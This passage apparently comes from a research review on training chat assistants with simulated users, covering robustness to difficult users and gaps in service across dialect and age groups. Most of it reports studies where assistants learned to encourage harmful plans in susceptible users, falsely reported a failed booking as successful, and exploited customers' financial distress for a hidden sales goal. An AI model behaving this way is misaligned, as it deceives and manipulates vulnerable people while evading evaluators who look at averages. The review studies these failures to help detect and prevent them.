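With the standard method, training on difficult users made no difference. The mixture's three-point lead is within the variation between repeated runs, which reached six points. On a second benchmark, training on difficult users made the assistant worse with easy users and no better with difficult ones.

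The standard method gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a good question gets no credit if the conversation fails for another reason. In the modified method, before each turn, the assistant notes what it needs to know and what is still missing. Training then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same point. An assistant trained this way on easy users alone did better with difficult users than any assistant trained on difficult users with the standard method. The table's figures for the modified method come from single runs, but with a smaller model, the method beat every alternative in all three runs.

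Telling the assistant to ask more made it ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but its success rate hardly changed. Real users are probably harder to handle than these simulated ones, because someone who forgets to mention a date leaves no marker in its place.

Neither Suh and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues gave extra weight to the worst-served users during training, as a max-min objective would. Difficult users appear more often in tests than in training. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates users who are impatient, wander off the subject, leave sentences unfinished or ask for unavailable services, and finds that leading assistants do significantly worse with them. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) searches automatically for simulated users who cause failures but still behave plausibly. Either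 method could supply the uncertainty set for robust training.

### Users who approve of bad advice

A good average can hide a group that the assistant serves badly. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. Simulated users also predicted the AAVE speakers' results less accurately, so a developer who relied on them would be less likely to notice the gap.

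These differences arose without anyone rewarding them, but training can also teach an assistant to treat a group differently because doing so raises its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on a thumbs up or thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for advice about a harmful plan, such as returning to drugs. Most gave a thumbs up to honest advice, but a few susceptible users gave one if the assistant encouraged them. These users' background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

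Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while still advising everyone else properly. It did so even when these users were not described as gullible.

If 2% of users are susceptible and the assistant gives harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, 98% of its advice is still good, so the average barely changes. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Standard tests may include none, and the assistants trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language.

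Robust objectives don't solve this problem if they use the same feedback. Suppose honest advice gets 90% approval from most users and 40% from susceptible ones, while an assistant that flatters only the susceptible users gets 90% from both groups. The second assistant scores slightly higher on average, 90% to 89%, and much higher under max-min, 90% to 40%, because the susceptible users appear to be the ones honest advice serves worst. It also ranks higher under minimax regret. To protect these users, the developer needs a measure of their outcomes that doesn't depend on their approval. CollabLLM partly has one, since it checks whether a program works or an answer is correct.

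In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the assistant began to talk users out of traveling instead. Adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes mixed success with training against manipulation, and warns that such training can reward subtler deception.

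Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they wrote the rule that made some of them reward bad advice. Their experiments show what training does if such users exist, but not how common such users are.

An assistant can also single out vulnerable people without any training on their feedback. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that have a hidden sales goal from a company. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant always recommends the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it recommends the voucher and gives the customer's money trouble as the reason.

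The researchers tested 15 models on 540 such choices. They compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Fourteen models pursued the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever followed the sales goal. In the nine open models, a sales goal increased the use of the customer's situation as a sales argument, and the increase was 10.4 points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely than knowledgeable ones to face such arguments, so a developer can't assume which users are at risk.

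Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether real customers would give in. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from a GPT-4o advisor that had a hidden goal. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose at least fivefold. They still rated the advisor as helpful, so satisfaction scores would not have revealed the harm.

Jiang and colleagues also trained programs to recognize such sales arguments from the assistant's reply alone. The programs were right 79% of the time, compared with at most 62% on average for language models without special training. They did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.
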